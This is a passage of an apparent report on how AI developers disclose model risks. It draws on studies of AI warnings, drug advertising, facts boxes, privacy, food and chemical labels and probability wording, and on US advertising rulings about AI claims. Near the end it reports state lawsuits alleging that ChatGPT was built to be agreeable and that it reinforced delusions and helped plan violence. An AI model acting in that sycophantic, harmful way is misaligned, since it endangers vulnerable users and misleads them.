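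On the logic questions, the reminder significantly raised the ratio, as people followed more of the good advice and less of the bad. On the jar task, they moved less toward the AI's estimate but did not get better at judging when the estimate would help. The reminder did not significantly improve the accuracy of their final answers on either task.

Of the other two, more elaborate interventions, one highlighted words that the model had generated with low certainty, and the other hinted at the answer without stating it. Neither significantly raised the ratio on either task. In some conditions, people gained more confidence after a wrong decision about the advice than after a right one, so self-reported confidence is a poor substitute for measuring behavior.

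This experiment suggests that a warning can change what people do, but that the effect depends on the task and may not lead to better answers. Blanchard and colleagues cite it as the most direct evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behavior. That is hard to reconcile with the logic questions, where a simple reminder did improve behavior. Participants saw the notice only four times, and Bo and colleagues doubt that the effect would last, because people learn to ignore a notice they see every day.

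Warren and colleagues mention an experiment in which a chatbot introduced answers with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." These phrases affected trust and reliance, but people were highly sensitive to the exact wording. A company therefore cannot assume that a warning it has tested will still work after the marketing department rewrites it.

Warnings about specific failures look more promising than general cautions. Cabrera and colleagues (2023), cited by Blanchard and colleagues, found that telling people where an AI system tended to fail helped them catch errors in three kinds of task. By the same logic, "this model often invents legal citations" should be more useful on a product page than "AI can make mistakes," although nobody seems to have compared the two on a real one.

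In an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2025), explanations made people rely more on an AI's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong, while citing sources reduced reliance on wrong answers. If safety claims work the same way, a company's fluent explanation of why it considers its model safe could reassure readers even when the reasoning is weak. A link to the test result would then be less likely to mislead, at least for readers who open it.

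Advertising may also weaken a warning. Blanchard and colleagues point out that an organization that posts a disclaimer usually also promotes the product as reliable, which can suppress the doubt the disclaimer is meant to create. The teams led by Ibrahim, Bo and Warren tested their warnings without advertising around them, so their results may overstate how well the same warnings would work at the bottom of an enthusiastic launch post.

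### "High capability" and safety levels

No published experiment appears to have tested whether ordinary readers understand the terms that frontier developers use for hazards, such as "High capability," "Critical" or "ASL-3." The nearest study is *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), a survey of 960 people in the United States. Respondents described a wider variety of risks than earlier research had suggested the public knew about, but the survey also found gaps. Its authors warn that people can be skilled at using AI while knowing little about the harmful ways companies may develop it.

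That survey measured what people already knew about AI and did not test how they would interpret a company's rating. A shopper could reasonably read "High capability in biology" as praise. Somebody who recognizes it as a warning may still think the company has demonstrated the danger, or that the rating applies to the product after safeguards. The interviews about confidence give some reason for concern, because eight people gave even that everyday word several incompatible meanings.

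Testing these terms would be fairly easy. Researchers could randomly assign people to read one of three descriptions of GPT-6 Astra's biology rating: the summary, which calls the model High; the detailed section, which calls this a precaution; or a plain sentence such as "We could not rule out that the model can help people make biological weapons, so we added safeguards." They could then ask questions with known answers:

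- Has the company shown that the model has this ability?
- Does the rating describe the model before or after safeguards?
- What evidence could change the rating?

The researchers could also ask how likely people think harm is, how much they trust the company and which description they prefer. To measure behavior, they could offer a link to the system card and record who opens it. Showing half the participants the description inside a launch post would test whether the surrounding promotion changes the answers. None of this requires access to the model, so a company could test a draft description before publishing it.

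## Experiments on drug, food, privacy and hazard information

Researchers were testing short warnings about medicines, food and chemicals long before AI labels existed, and they later tested similar warnings for websites. Their findings about format probably apply to AI too, but the content is harder to copy because AI developers have few measurements of their most serious hazards. A drug company, by contrast, knows the dose and has counted side effects in clinical trials, and a food company can measure the salt.

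### Drug advertising in the United States

Every prescription drug in the US has a label, a long document meant mainly for doctors. The manufacturer writes it, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Companies may also advertise the drug to the public, but the ad must have "fair balance," meaning that it presents the risks about as prominently as the benefits.

Federal law requires each prescription drug ad to include a "brief summary" of the drug's side effects, effectiveness and contraindications (reasons not to take it). According to Mondaq's *FDA Proposes To Eliminate "Adequate Provision" For Broadcast Prescription Drug Advertising*, the full summary covers essentially every risk on the label and would take several minutes to read aloud for most drugs. Television and radio ads can therefore use a form of layered disclosure instead, giving a "major statement" of the most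 important risks and telling the audience where to find the label. FDA calls this pointer "adequate provision."

FDA's *Direct-to-Consumer Prescription Drug Advertisements* (2023) sets five standards for the major statement, which companies have had to meet since November 2024. The ad must use language consumers readily understand, and the risks must be at least as easy to hear as the rest of the ad. On television, the same information must appear as text while the announcer speaks, and the text must be easy to read. The ad may not include sounds or images likely to interfere with comprehension. FDA's justification resembles the economic theory of disclosure. FDA reasons that drug companies have ample reason to show their products in a good light, but that this does not ensure they explain the drawbacks clearly.

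The FDA also cites research in which some consumers wrongly believed that companies could not advertise drugs with serious side effects. AI customers could similarly mistake a model's presence on the market for proof that it is harmless.

The Trump administration regards adequate provision as a loophole. It planned to propose a rule in December 2026 that would require complete safety information in the ad itself, according to Axios' *Trump plan could make drug ad safety warnings even longer* (2026). The existing rule applies until FDA finalizes a new one, and RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, notes that the agency does not always meet its timetable. Some drug law experts told Axios that fuller warnings could confuse consumers. According to Mondaq, FDA has acknowledged that such warnings would make broadcast ads prohibitively long and expensive.

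An AI product page that refers readers to a system card resembles a drug ad that refers them to the drug's label, but the label has been through FDA's approval process, and system cards have no equivalent process. Even an approved label can be incomplete. In *The Drug Facts Box*, Schwartz and Woloshin (2013) give the example of Zometa, a drug for dangerously high calcium levels in cancer patients. Its label warned that an unapproved higher dose damaged the kidneys but did not mention that 33% of patients on that dose had died in the trials, compared with 19% on the approved dose.

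### Drug facts boxes

Only 13% of the magazine drug ads that Schwartz and Woloshin analyzed gave any data on benefits, although all of them included side effects. AI launch posts usually do the opposite, giving many performance figures but few numbers about hazards.

Schwartz and Woloshin designed the drug facts box to supply the missing numbers. This one-page table shows how often each outcome occurred with and without the drug. Their box for Abilify, an antipsychotic that doctors can add to an antidepressant, shows that patients on it improved 3 points more on a 60-point depression scale than patients on a placebo. It also shows that an additional 21% of patients developed akathisia, a severe restlessness. Abilify's print ad gave no figure for the benefit and listed akathisia among milder complaints such as headaches.

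With their colleague Gilbert Welch, they tested the box in two randomized national trials published in 2009. Wiencke describes the design in *Drug info boxes contain "just the facts, ma'am"*. In the first trial, 109 people saw ads for two heartburn drugs with a facts box for each, while 122 saw the ads with the standard list of risks. The drug names were invented but the data were real, and one drug clearly worked better. The second trial used two drugs for preventing heart disease.

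The table compares these results with those of a later British trial, which used the same facts in both formats.

| What people got right | With facts box | Without | What the comparison group saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the better heartburn drug | 68% | 31% | Ads and standard risk list |
| Knew it was "a lot more effective" | 70% | 8% | Ads and standard risk list |
| Knew how much a drug cut heart attack risk | 72% | 9% | Ads and standard risk list |
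| Average score on questions about antibiotics or flu vaccine | 80% | 70% | The same facts as text |

In the heart disease trial, 65% of the comparison group overestimated the drug's benefit by a factor of ten or more. But this group had seen no benefit data, so the first three rows mostly show the effect of giving readers facts they lacked. Schwartz and Woloshin also had a commercial interest, as cofounders and shareholders of a company called Informulary.

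In *Risk communication in tables versus text*, Brick, McDowell and Freeman (2020) randomly assigned 2,305 UK adults to read about a treatment in either a table or a text with the same content, then asked them 12 questions while the information was still on the screen. The table raised scores by about ten percentage points and appeared to help people at every level of education. About six weeks later, people who had seen the table correctly answered 30% of the questions from memory, compared with 28% for those who had read the text. The format did not change how many people would recommend the treatment to a relative.

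A developer that copies the table but omits the inconvenient facts should therefore expect only the smaller benefit. *Public Understanding of Risk and Benefit of Mifepristone* supports putting content first. In this randomized trial, 311 women read one of three texts about an abortion drug: the FDA's, a vendor's, or one that researchers built around the facts most critical to the decision. Readers found the researchers' text and the FDA's equally readable, but average comprehension scores were 6.3 for the researchers' text and 5.4 for the FDA's.

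Readers are also poor judges of how well they understand what they read. People in Brick's experiment felt equally informed whether they had read the table or the text. Ngai, Bradbury and Homm (2026) report the opposite mismatch in *Interactive Machine Learning Interfaces for Disease Risk Prediction*, where their 15 participants often understood a display of diabetes risk better than they initially believed. The sample was small and consisted of the researchers' friends, classmates and relatives, but the finding is another reason to test AI disclosures with questions that have right answers.

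A facts box for an AI model could report how often the model invents legal citations, next to the rate for an older model. It could not give comparable figures for biological attacks, because nobody has counted attacks with and without the model. The developer has only proxies, such as scores on virology tests. Medicine also uses proxies, called surrogate endpoints. A trial may show that a drug lowers cholesterol without showing whether it prevents heart attacks.

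Schwartz and Woloshin tested whether a short explanation could help the public distinguish drugs shown to improve health from drugs shown only to improve a test result. In a national trial with 2,944 people, 71% of those who got the explanation chose a drug shown to reduce heart attacks over one shown only to lower cholesterol, compared with 59% of the control group. A similar note about the uncertain safety of new drugs raised the share who chose an equally effective older drug from 34% to 53%.

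These results are probably the most useful in the drug literature for AI companies, because they concern the quality of evidence and not only the size of a risk. They suggest that many buyers could use a sentence such as "This score comes from a written test, and we do not know whether it predicts success in a laboratory." Many would still miss the point, though, since nearly half of those who read the note about new drugs did not choose the older one.

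Drug information can also be provisional. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* (Wang, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes accelerated approval, under which FDA lets companies sell a drug based on surrogate endpoints while further trials continue. For about a quarter of the cancer uses that FDA approved this way between 2012 and 2020, later trials showed that the drug did not work. FDA approved Makena in 2011 to prevent premature births and withdrew approval in 2023, after the follow-up trial found no meaningful benefit. Drug companies must run a follow-up trial, though it is often late, whereas a provisional AI classification can simply lapse when the next model comes out.

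### Shorter lists, and text with speech

Citeline's *Less Is More* reported that FDA was considering limiting the risks in television drug ads to those that are severe, serious or actionable (meaning that patients can do something about them). That would have been a move in the opposite direction from its current plan. *Serious and actionable risks, plus disclosure* (Betts, Boudewyns and colleagues, 2018) tested the idea on 1,500 US adults with depression, insomnia or high cholesterol. Each watched one of four versions of a drug ad, which had either the usual risk statement or a shorter one, with or without a line telling viewers that it did not include every risk.

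People who heard the shorter statement were better at remembering the drug's risks and recognizing its benefits. The line saying that some risks were left out did not interfere with either. Between 63% and 70% of viewers later recognized that line, after a correction for guessing. The results suggest that the complete list the FDA now wants in ads would be hard to remember, although the experiment did not test it.

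Public Citizen, a consumer group, called the FDA's research on shorter risk lists flawed and too narrow. It wanted ads to keep all their current risks and make the serious ones more prominent. But prominence alone may not help much. In *Testimonials and Informational Videos on Branded Prescription Drug Websites*, people with acid reflux recalled only slightly more risks (0.14 standard deviations) when a drug's website displayed them more prominently.

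An AI launch post could easily borrow the extra line: "These are the main risks for customers. The system card describes others." Choosing which risks to put in the short list is harder. Drug ads help people decide which risks to accept for themselves. A patient who hears that a drug is dangerous with alcohol can stop drinking, and a lawyer who hears that a model invents citations can check them. But a customer can do very little about the chance that a stranger will use the same model to build a weapon, and the worst AI hazards mostly fall on people who never bought the product. A short list for customers therefore cannot replace a statement to the public about those hazards.

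FDA had better evidence for showing risks as text while an announcer reads them out. In its Distraction Study, viewers understood the risks better when key words from the audio appeared on screen at the same time. The study did not find that cheerful pictures reduced understanding, although FDA had suspected they would distract viewers. The agency still prohibited distracting elements, citing other research. AI companies could use matching text and speech in video ads and filmed launches, but the finding has no obvious use in written posts.

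### Privacy notices

In *Standardizing Privacy Notices*, Kelley, Cesca and colleagues (2010) compared several formats for privacy notices, including short and layered ones and a table modeled on a nutrition label. The table's rows listed types of personal information, and its columns showed how a company used or shared them. In an online study, 764 participants found answers more accurately and quickly, and enjoyed reading more, with standardized formats than with ordinary privacy policies.

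In *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016) rewrote a privacy notice using recommended simplification techniques, including a warning label, and asked people to share personal information. The simpler versions had little or no effect on what people understood, what they shared or what rights they expected to have.

Kelley and colleagues gave people questions to answer from the notice, so everybody had a reason to read it. Ben-Shahar and Chilton's participants had to decide for themselves whether the notice was worth reading. A procurement officer comparing two AI models is more like the first group, while someone installing a chatbot is more like the second. A standard table therefore seems worthwhile for business buyers even if most consumers ignore it.

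In an earlier study, *A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies and Formats*, McDonald, Reeder and colleagues (2009) gave 749 internet users either full policies, a standardized report or a short, layered notice that linked to the full policy. People answered questions faster with the layered notice than with the full policy, but less accurately. A short layer can make readers think they have seen enough, and system card summaries carry the same risk.

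Privacy tables are also easier to compare across companies than AI tables would be, because companies broadly agree on what it means to share a customer's location with advertisers. OpenAI's "High" and Anthropic's "CB-1" have separate definitions, so putting them in adjacent columns would suggest a comparison that neither company has made.

### Food labels

Survey results can overstate how well front-of-pack food labels work in shops. In *Objective Understanding of Front-of-Package Nutrition Labels*, Egnell, Talati and colleagues (2018) asked people in 12 countries to rank foods by nutritional quality, first without labels and then with one of five designs. Nutri-Score, which gives each food a color and a letter from A to E, improved the rankings most. The design that listed amounts as percentages of a daily intake, with no rating, helped least.

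*Effects of front-of-pack labels on the nutritional quality of supermarket food purchases* (Dubois, Albuquerque et al., 2021) then tested four labels in 60 French supermarkets. The effects on purchases were on average 17 times smaller than in comparable laboratory studies. Nutri-Score again performed best. It raised sales of the healthiest third of products in a category by 14% but did not reduce sales of the least healthy ones.

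The experiments on AI cards and warnings took place in conditions much more like a laboratory than a store. For example, people who used Bogucka's impact assessment card had to read it to complete their task. A label on a real product page would probably have a much smaller effect.

Labels can also influence producers. *A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors and Industry Practices* (Shangguan, Afshin and colleagues, 2019) pooled 60 studies. Labels reduced people's calorie intake by about 7%. They were also associated with a 64% drop in the artificial trans fat in companies' products, although only a few studies measured trans fat. AI developers might respond similarly if every product page had to carry a particular figure. But a developer could train a model to do well on the test behind that figure without making the model safer, whereas removing trans fat does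 make food healthier.

Nutri-Score can give a food a single letter because a laboratory can measure its sugar, salt and fat, and a public formula turns those amounts into a grade. No accepted formula exists for combining an AI model's hacking ability, its help with biology and the strength of its safeguards. Even the food formula changed recently, when the countries behind Nutri-Score tightened it and some foods got a worse letter for the same recipe. Companies got two years to update their packaging, so during that period the same letter on two products could come from different formulas.

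### Words and numbers for probability

Experts and the public often understand words such as "likely" differently. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarizes climate research for governments, gives these words numerical definitions:

| Phrase | IPCC's meaning |
|---|---|
| Very likely | 90% or more |
| Likely | 66% or more |
| Unlikely | 33% or less |
| Very unlikely | 10% or less |

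Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, asked people what probability the panel meant by phrases such as "very likely" in sentences from its reports. Their estimates were too close to 50%, with "very likely" read as less probable than the panel intended and "very unlikely" as more probable. Giving people the table of definitions did not solve the problem. Putting the numerical range next to the phrase in the sentence worked better. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, found the same pattern in 24 countries.

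Describing a side effect in words can lead patients to overestimate its risk more than giving a number does. Knapp, Raynor and Berry (2004), in *Comparison of two methods of presenting risk information to patients about the side effects of medicines*, told some patients that constipation was a "common" side effect of a drug and told others that it affected 2.5% of users. On average, the first group estimated the risk at 34% and the second at 8%.

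In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Some readers may take "low" to mean one chance in ten and others one in a million. Giving a numerical range in the same sentence would help, if the company has one. The IPCC can often base such ranges on long records and many models, but no comparable record exists for AI catastrophes, and a precise percentage could make a guess look like a measurement. It is safer for AI companies to give numbers for what they have counted, such as the share of test runs in which the model misbehaved, and to state that this is not the rate in ordinary use.

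Companies also have to choose whether to state a change in risk in relative or absolute terms. An ad for Lipitor, a cholesterol drug, claimed that it cut the risk of stroke "by nearly half." Schwartz and Woloshin point out that the risk over four years fell from 2.8% to 1.5%, a difference of 1.3 percentage points. Many studies have shown that patients and doctors overestimate a drug's benefit when they see only the relative figure.

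Anthropic could have made a similar claim for Mythos 5.2. In the vulnerability test Anthropic cited at launch, the model missed 10.4% of the flaws, compared with 18.7% for Opus 5.5. "Misses 44% fewer vulnerabilities" would be true, but it sounds more impressive than a gain of 8 percentage points. Anthropic instead gave both models' scores, which is the better practice.

Frequencies such as "9 out of 10" help most when readers have to combine several probabilities. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, asked people to solve problems such as working out the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram has cancer. Participants reasoned correctly about 16% of the time with percentages and 46% with frequencies.

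AI safeguards can pose the same kind of problem. Suppose 10 out of a million conversations are dangerous, and a classifier catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It would flag 9 dangerous conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones, although the percentages make it sound accurate. A security researcher who wants to know how often the product will interrupt legitimate work needs the counts.

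For a single risk, percentages are usually enough. In another trial with 2,944 people, Schwartz and Woloshin found that percentages alone worked as well as percentages with frequencies, and sometimes better. Counts can also be misread. In the British trial, about 8% of those who left comments wrote about the sample size, often complaining that 100 or 1,000 patients were too few, apparently because they had read "out of 100" as the size of the study. A developer that reports a rate per 1,000 conversations should therefore state separately how many conversations it tested.

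### Chemical labels and safety data sheets

Chemical companies have used a short label and a longer document together for decades. The US and the EU have adopted most of the rules of the United Nations' Globally Harmonized System. Under this system, the label on a container has pictograms, a signal word ("Danger" for more severe hazards, "Warning" for less severe ones) and standard phrases such as "Causes severe skin burns and eye damage." The longer document, a safety data sheet, has 16 sections in a fixed order, including ones on first aid, exposure limits and toxicity.

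A chemical's label and its safety data sheet describe its hazards in the same words. Suppliers classify the chemical by set criteria, which determine the phrases on the label, and section 2 of the data sheet repeats those phrases. AI companies could adopt this practice immediately by using one agreed sentence for each classification on the product page and in every section of the system card.

Chemical labels describe hazard, not risk. A corrosive acid gets the same pictogram in a locked cabinet as on a kitchen table, and the data sheet explains how to limit exposure. AI capability ratings are similar because they describe the model before safeguards. But a chemist can measure exposure and compare it with a limit in the data sheet, while AI use has no comparable dose. One conversation could give an attacker the missing step, and another user could have thousands of harmless conversations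 about the same subject.

Standard symbols are not self-explanatory either. *Chemical hazard communication comprehensibility in South Africa* (Dalvie, Rother and London, 2014) found that workers and consumers generally recognized the skull and crossbones but understood many other symbols poorly. The flame symbol shows its hazard directly, but the health hazard pictogram, a person with a starburst on the chest, covers cancer, infertility, breathing allergies and several other dangers that nobody could work out from the picture. Readers also have to learn what "High capability" means.

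US employers must train workers to read chemical labels, but AI customers cannot expect similar training from anyone. Even so, *Hazard Communication in the 21st Century Workplace* (US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, 2004) cites a study in which literate workers understood only about 60% of the health and safety information on data sheets. Those sheets predate the mandatory 16-section format, so workers may understand newer ones better.

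Numbered categories are also a problem because their order varies between systems. In the harmonized system, Category 1 is the most severe. On the diamond-shaped signs that American firefighters use, 4 is the most severe and 0 means minimal hazard. A worker who knows one system can badly misread the other. Anthropic's numbers rise with the level of danger, but a customer who sees "CB-1" for the first time cannot tell that from the label.

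US rules give a chemical manufacturer that learns of a significant new hazard three months to update the data sheet and six months to change the label. These deadlines make sense for a chemical that stays on sale for decades, but they are too slow for AI. Mythos 5.1 had been out for only ten weeks when Anthropic released its successor.

A product's label can change even when the product stays the same. In 2020 the EU classified certain powders of the white pigment titanium dioxide as suspected of causing cancer when inhaled. Suppliers had to apply the classification from October 2021. An EU court annulled it in November 2022 because the assessment behind it was flawed, and the EU's highest court upheld that decision in 2025. Someone comparing containers from different years could have concluded that the pigment had changed. When AI companies reclassify a model that is still on sale, they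 can prevent the same confusion by stating on the product page whether the model, the evidence or the definition has changed.

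## Advertising rulings and lawsuits over AI claims

No rule prescribes the wording of AI product pages, as one does for chemical labels, but US law forbids companies to mislead customers about any product. Regulators, customers and the advertising industry's own watchdog have begun to apply this rule to AI. Most of the finished cases concern what a product could do, while the largest disputes over whether a product was safe are only beginning.

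### The deception test

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices. In a policy statement for Congress, the FTC (1983) set out a three-step test for deception.

First, the company's claim, omission or practice must be likely to mislead people. The FTC does not have to show that anyone was actually misled. It looks at the whole ad to determine what it implies, and in harder cases it asks for outside evidence of how people understand it. An omission counts if it makes the rest of the ad misleading, but companies need not include every fact that would help customers.

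Second, the FTC judges an ad by its net impression, which is the overall message a reasonable consumer would take from it, whatever the fine print says. A company is not liable for foolish misreadings, such as the belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But if an ad has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the company is liable for the false one. When an ad targets a particular group, such as children or doctors, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would read it.

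Third, the claim or omission must be material, meaning it is likely to affect what people buy or how they use it. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, along with claims and omissions that significantly involve health or safety.

A company that advertised its model as "rated High in biology" could fail this test even though the statement was literally true, because a buyer could reasonably mistake the hazard rating for praise and choose the model for that reason.

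### Evidence, puffery and opinion

A company must also have evidence for a factual claim before making it, a requirement called substantiation. The FTC (1984) requires a "reasonable basis," and the amount of evidence needed depends on factors including the type of product, the cost of getting the evidence, the consequences if the claim is false and what experts consider reasonable. An advertiser that writes "tests prove" must have the tests. Evidence found later may persuade the FTC not to bring a case, but it does not excuse the company for lacking evidence when it made the claim.

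The FTC's *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims* requires stronger support for claims about a product's safety features. They need scientific evidence from qualified people, using methods that their profession generally accepts as accurate. For some AI hazards, such methods may not exist yet. Anthropic doubts that its DNA-fragment test predicts success in a laboratory, and OpenAI has retired several hazard tests. A developer would struggle to show that screening requests for help with biological weapons makes its model safe, though it can easily show that it screens them.

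The FTC generally ignores puffery, meaning boasts that ordinary customers don't take seriously. But it did not accept "electronic miracle" as puffery when a company used the phrase to describe its television antenna, because the phrase lent weight to the company's other exaggerated claims.

A superlative can also be a factual claim. Samsung called one of its refrigerators "the industry's smartest fridge." BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Finds Certain Samsung Bespoke Refrigerator Claims Supported* (2025) reports that the National Advertising Division (NAD), an advertising industry self-regulatory body, treated this as a claim that Samsung's product was superior to competitors'. NAD found the claim supported because Samsung's connected features were unique.

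The FTC also does not challenge honest opinions if consumers understand their source and limits. A developer's judgment that catastrophic risk is low could qualify. It would be deceptive if the developer did not believe it or misdescribed the testing behind it, or if readers reasonably took it as established fact and it was wrong.

### Apple's "Available Now"

NAD has published some of the most detailed decisions on AI advertising. It applies much the same principles as the FTC, and it opened the AI cases described here on its own initiative. Its decisions do not have the force of law, but regulators and plaintiffs' lawyers do cite them, according to a legal commentary carried by Mondaq (2026).

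In June 2024 Apple announced Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features, and in September it released the iPhone 16. According to *Case #7410* (2025) from the National Advertising Division (NAD), Apple released the first of the features on October 28, image tools and a ChatGPT integration on December 11, and Priority Notifications on March 31, 2025. Apple had still not released a more capable version of the Siri assistant when NAD closed the case that April. Yet Apple had put "Available Now" at the top of its Apple Intelligence web page, above descriptions of all these features.

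Apple argued that it had told customers about the timing. A footnote led to a small notice at the bottom of the page: "Some features will become available in software updates in the coming months." Apple also pointed to its press releases and to a support page that listed the current features. NAD rejected this argument because the claims didn't link to the press releases or support page, and because the disclosures contradicted the headline. It decided that any limit on a feature's availability must be part of the main claim.

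The National Advertising Division (NAD) accepted Apple's later disclosure for Siri, a bold sentence directly under each claim saying that the feature was in development and would come with a future software update. Apple disagreed with some of NAD's findings but agreed to follow its recommendations. Apple also withdrew a commercial for the new Siri, so NAD did not rule on it.

NAD had no survey of how iPhone buyers understood the page, so it relied on its own judgment, as its procedures allow. That seems reasonable for a word as plain as "now," but NAD's judgment would be less reliable for an untested term such as "High capability."

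iPhone buyers also sued, and courts combined eight class actions into one, *Landsheft v. Apple*. The buyers argued that they had paid extra for features their phones did not have. Loeb & Loeb's *When AI Marketing Gets Ahead of AI Engineering* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, describes how they calculated the loss. A consumer survey put the price premium from the Siri marketing at 5.5%. Multiplied by an average price of about $1,110 and roughly 37 million phones, that comes to about $2.26 billion. Apple agreed to pay $250 million, or 11% of that figure.

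Apple argued, among other defenses, that people buy iPhones for many reasons besides Siri and that any damages disappear once the advertised features arrive. Because the case settled, no court ruled on the damages argument. It is hard to reconcile with the FTC's rule that a company must have support for a claim when making it, although a court might still decide that customers who eventually got the features had lost little.

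A federal judge gave the settlement preliminary approval on July 17, 2026. Buyers have until December 21 to file claims, and the final hearing is on February 24, 2027 (Levine, 2026, *Apple Intelligence Settlement*). Apple denies all the allegations, and the court has not decided who is right. In a statement, the company said that it had introduced dozens of AI features since 2024 and that the dispute concerned "two additional features" (MacRumors, 2026, *Apple to Pay $250 Million to Settle Class Action*).

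Buyers can expect $25 per phone, or up to $95 if few people file claims and less than $25 if many do. The $250 million would cover $25 payments for at most 10 million of the 37 million phones.

### Microsoft's file limits and productivity figures

The National Advertising Division (NAD) does not require companies to disclose every limit. Its *Case #7390* (2025) deals with Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant sold mainly to businesses. Microsoft advertised that Copilot could summarize "large amounts of data." NAD took this to mean that there were no important limits on the files Copilot could handle, but a Microsoft support page gave a limit of 80,000 words for summaries and 3,000 words for rewriting.

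NAD noted that Microsoft had not linked the support pages to the claims and that the pages were not clear disclosures. But Microsoft's internal data showed that very few customers complained about the limits and very few requests failed because of them. NAD concluded that the limits did not affect how people used Copilot, and it did not ask for a disclosure.

These data are limited as evidence of materiality because they cover people who already had Copilot, some of whom may have learned to avoid long files. They cannot show whether a law firm with 300-page contracts would have bought a different product if it had known.

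NAD was stricter about Business Chat, a chatbot within Copilot. Microsoft used the name "Copilot" for this chatbot as well as for the assistants in Word and PowerPoint, and advertised the product as "working seamlessly across all your data." Business Chat could produce only text, which users had to copy into a document or presentation. NAD thought customers might not understand the difference and recommended that Microsoft clearly disclose any important limits.

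Microsoft also claimed that 67%, 70% and 75% of users "say they are more productive" over 6, 10 and more than 10 weeks. The figures accurately reported a survey of 885 users, but NAD objected because, even with the word "say", the exact percentages and time periods suggested that Microsoft had measured productivity, when users had only judged their own. By the same reasoning, a survey of engineers who believe an AI model has doubled their speed would not support a claim that it has. Microsoft dropped several other claims during the inquiry, including one about finishing everyday tasks 29% faster, and NAD did not rule on those.

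Microsoft argued that its customers were professionals who could ask questions during a sales process of around nine months. NAD replied that a sales process cannot correct a misleading claim that drew the customer into it. Microsoft disagreed with some of NAD's conclusions but agreed to follow its recommendations. NAD would probably reject the same argument from frontier developers that sell to businesses. According to the 2026 commentary in Mondaq, many of the FTC's recent AI cases also involve claims made to other businesses, and the same standards apply.

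### A refrigerator and a baby monitor

An article on Mondaq describes a refrigerator whose maker claimed that it "automatically recognizes" food, so that owners "always know" what is inside. The system recognized 37 foods, and only if they were in the main compartment and either unpackaged or in clear containers. The article does not name the maker, but the number matches Samsung's AI Vision. Samsung later wrote that AI Vision had been able to recognize up to 37 types of fresh food, along with 50 types of processed food registered in advance.

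Samsung agreed to change its claims about AI Vision during NAD's inquiry, so NAD never decided whether they were misleading. Stating how many foods AI Vision recognizes would have corrected the ad. "Recognizes 37 fresh foods" is less exciting than "always know," but it gives the buyer an accurate idea of the product. Samsung has since announced a version that recognizes more foods, so the ad would also have to specify which model the number applied to.

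NAD ruled on a baby monitor, the Tiny Traveler, in a decision summarized by BBB National Programs (2025). The maker, Horizon Brands, advertised that the monitor could detect laughing and crying. In the company's internal tests, accuracy averaged around 89% for laughs and 78% for cries. Detection worked only if the baby was in the frame and a certain distance from the camera.

NAD found that Horizon could call the monitor "AI-powered" because it contained an AI chip. But NAD considered the testing too limited to support the detection claims as Horizon had presented them. Horizon offered to explain the limits in a disclosure. *NAD Examines AI Claims*, by the law firm Kelley Drye, reports that NAD welcomed the offer but did not think it was enough, probably because it wanted the limits in the claim itself or closer to it.

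Adding the 78% figure to the ad would not have been enough either. If it means the share of cries detected, the monitor missed more than one in five. Parents could easily assume that this rate applied wherever they put the camera, so they would also need to know about the distance and the frame.

NAD told Horizon to drop language suggesting that the monitor could "ensure" a baby's safety so that parents could "rest easy." It distinguished between giving parents information to act on and promising that the technology would keep the child safe. AI developers have the same choice when they describe safeguards. A developer that writes "We screen conversations for signs of weapons development" is describing a tool, but it would have a hard time substantiating a promise such as "Our safeguards prevent misuse."

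### Where a qualification has to go

A company must put any limit that changes a headline's meaning in the headline or right next to it, not just in a footnote or a linked document. The FTC's statement is a little more flexible than NAD's decisions. The FTC warns that accurate text may not correct a false headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline, but it also considers how important the missing information is and whether people can find it elsewhere.

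The same principle applies to demonstrations. When Google launched Gemini in December 2023, it released a video in which the model appeared to respond live to speech and video. Google had used still images and text prompts, and had shortened the responses. According to the Mondaq article about the refrigerator, NAD suggested that a brief notice, "sequences shortened throughout," was not enough to correct the impression. Google voluntarily unlisted the video.

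This rule still allows layered disclosure. A company can leave the evidence for a claim to the system card, but the launch post must include any fact that would change how customers understand the claim. The table applies this distinction to statements about recent models. No regulator is known to have ruled on any of these statements.

| Claim in promotional material | What belongs next to it | What the system card can hold |
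|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench | It had seen some of the flaws in training | Scoring method and results on newer flaws |
| Astra can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems | Only approved security users get the full capability | Targets, tools and time allowed |
| A cybersecurity score in the Fable 5.2 column | The score belongs to Mythos 5.2 | How the two versions' safeguards differ |
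| Mythos 5.2 is Anthropic's best model for finding vulnerabilities | It is about level with Opus 5.5 on Anthropic's other evaluations | The scores on those evaluations |

Anthropic already labels the Mythos scores in its table cells, which is much closer to Apple's corrected Siri page than to Apple's original footnote. The footnote comparing Mythos 5.2 with Opus 5.5 is harder to defend if the comparison would change some buyers' decisions.

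The research on long lists of drug risks suggests that too many qualifications would make the headline useless. Materiality lets a company leave out limits that rarely matter, but the company should test which limits those are with potential buyers as well as with data on existing users.

### Claims that ChatGPT is safe

On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in its own state court. According to Report.az's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, the states claim that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that the chatbot reinforces delusions, encourages dangerous behavior and helps people plan violence. They accuse OpenAI of breaking state consumer protection laws by misleading people about ChatGPT's safety, and of creating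 a public nuisance.

According to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026), the states allege that OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as safe and appropriate for young people without adequately disclosing the risks. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, said, "OpenAI is hurting kids and they are lying to Iowans."

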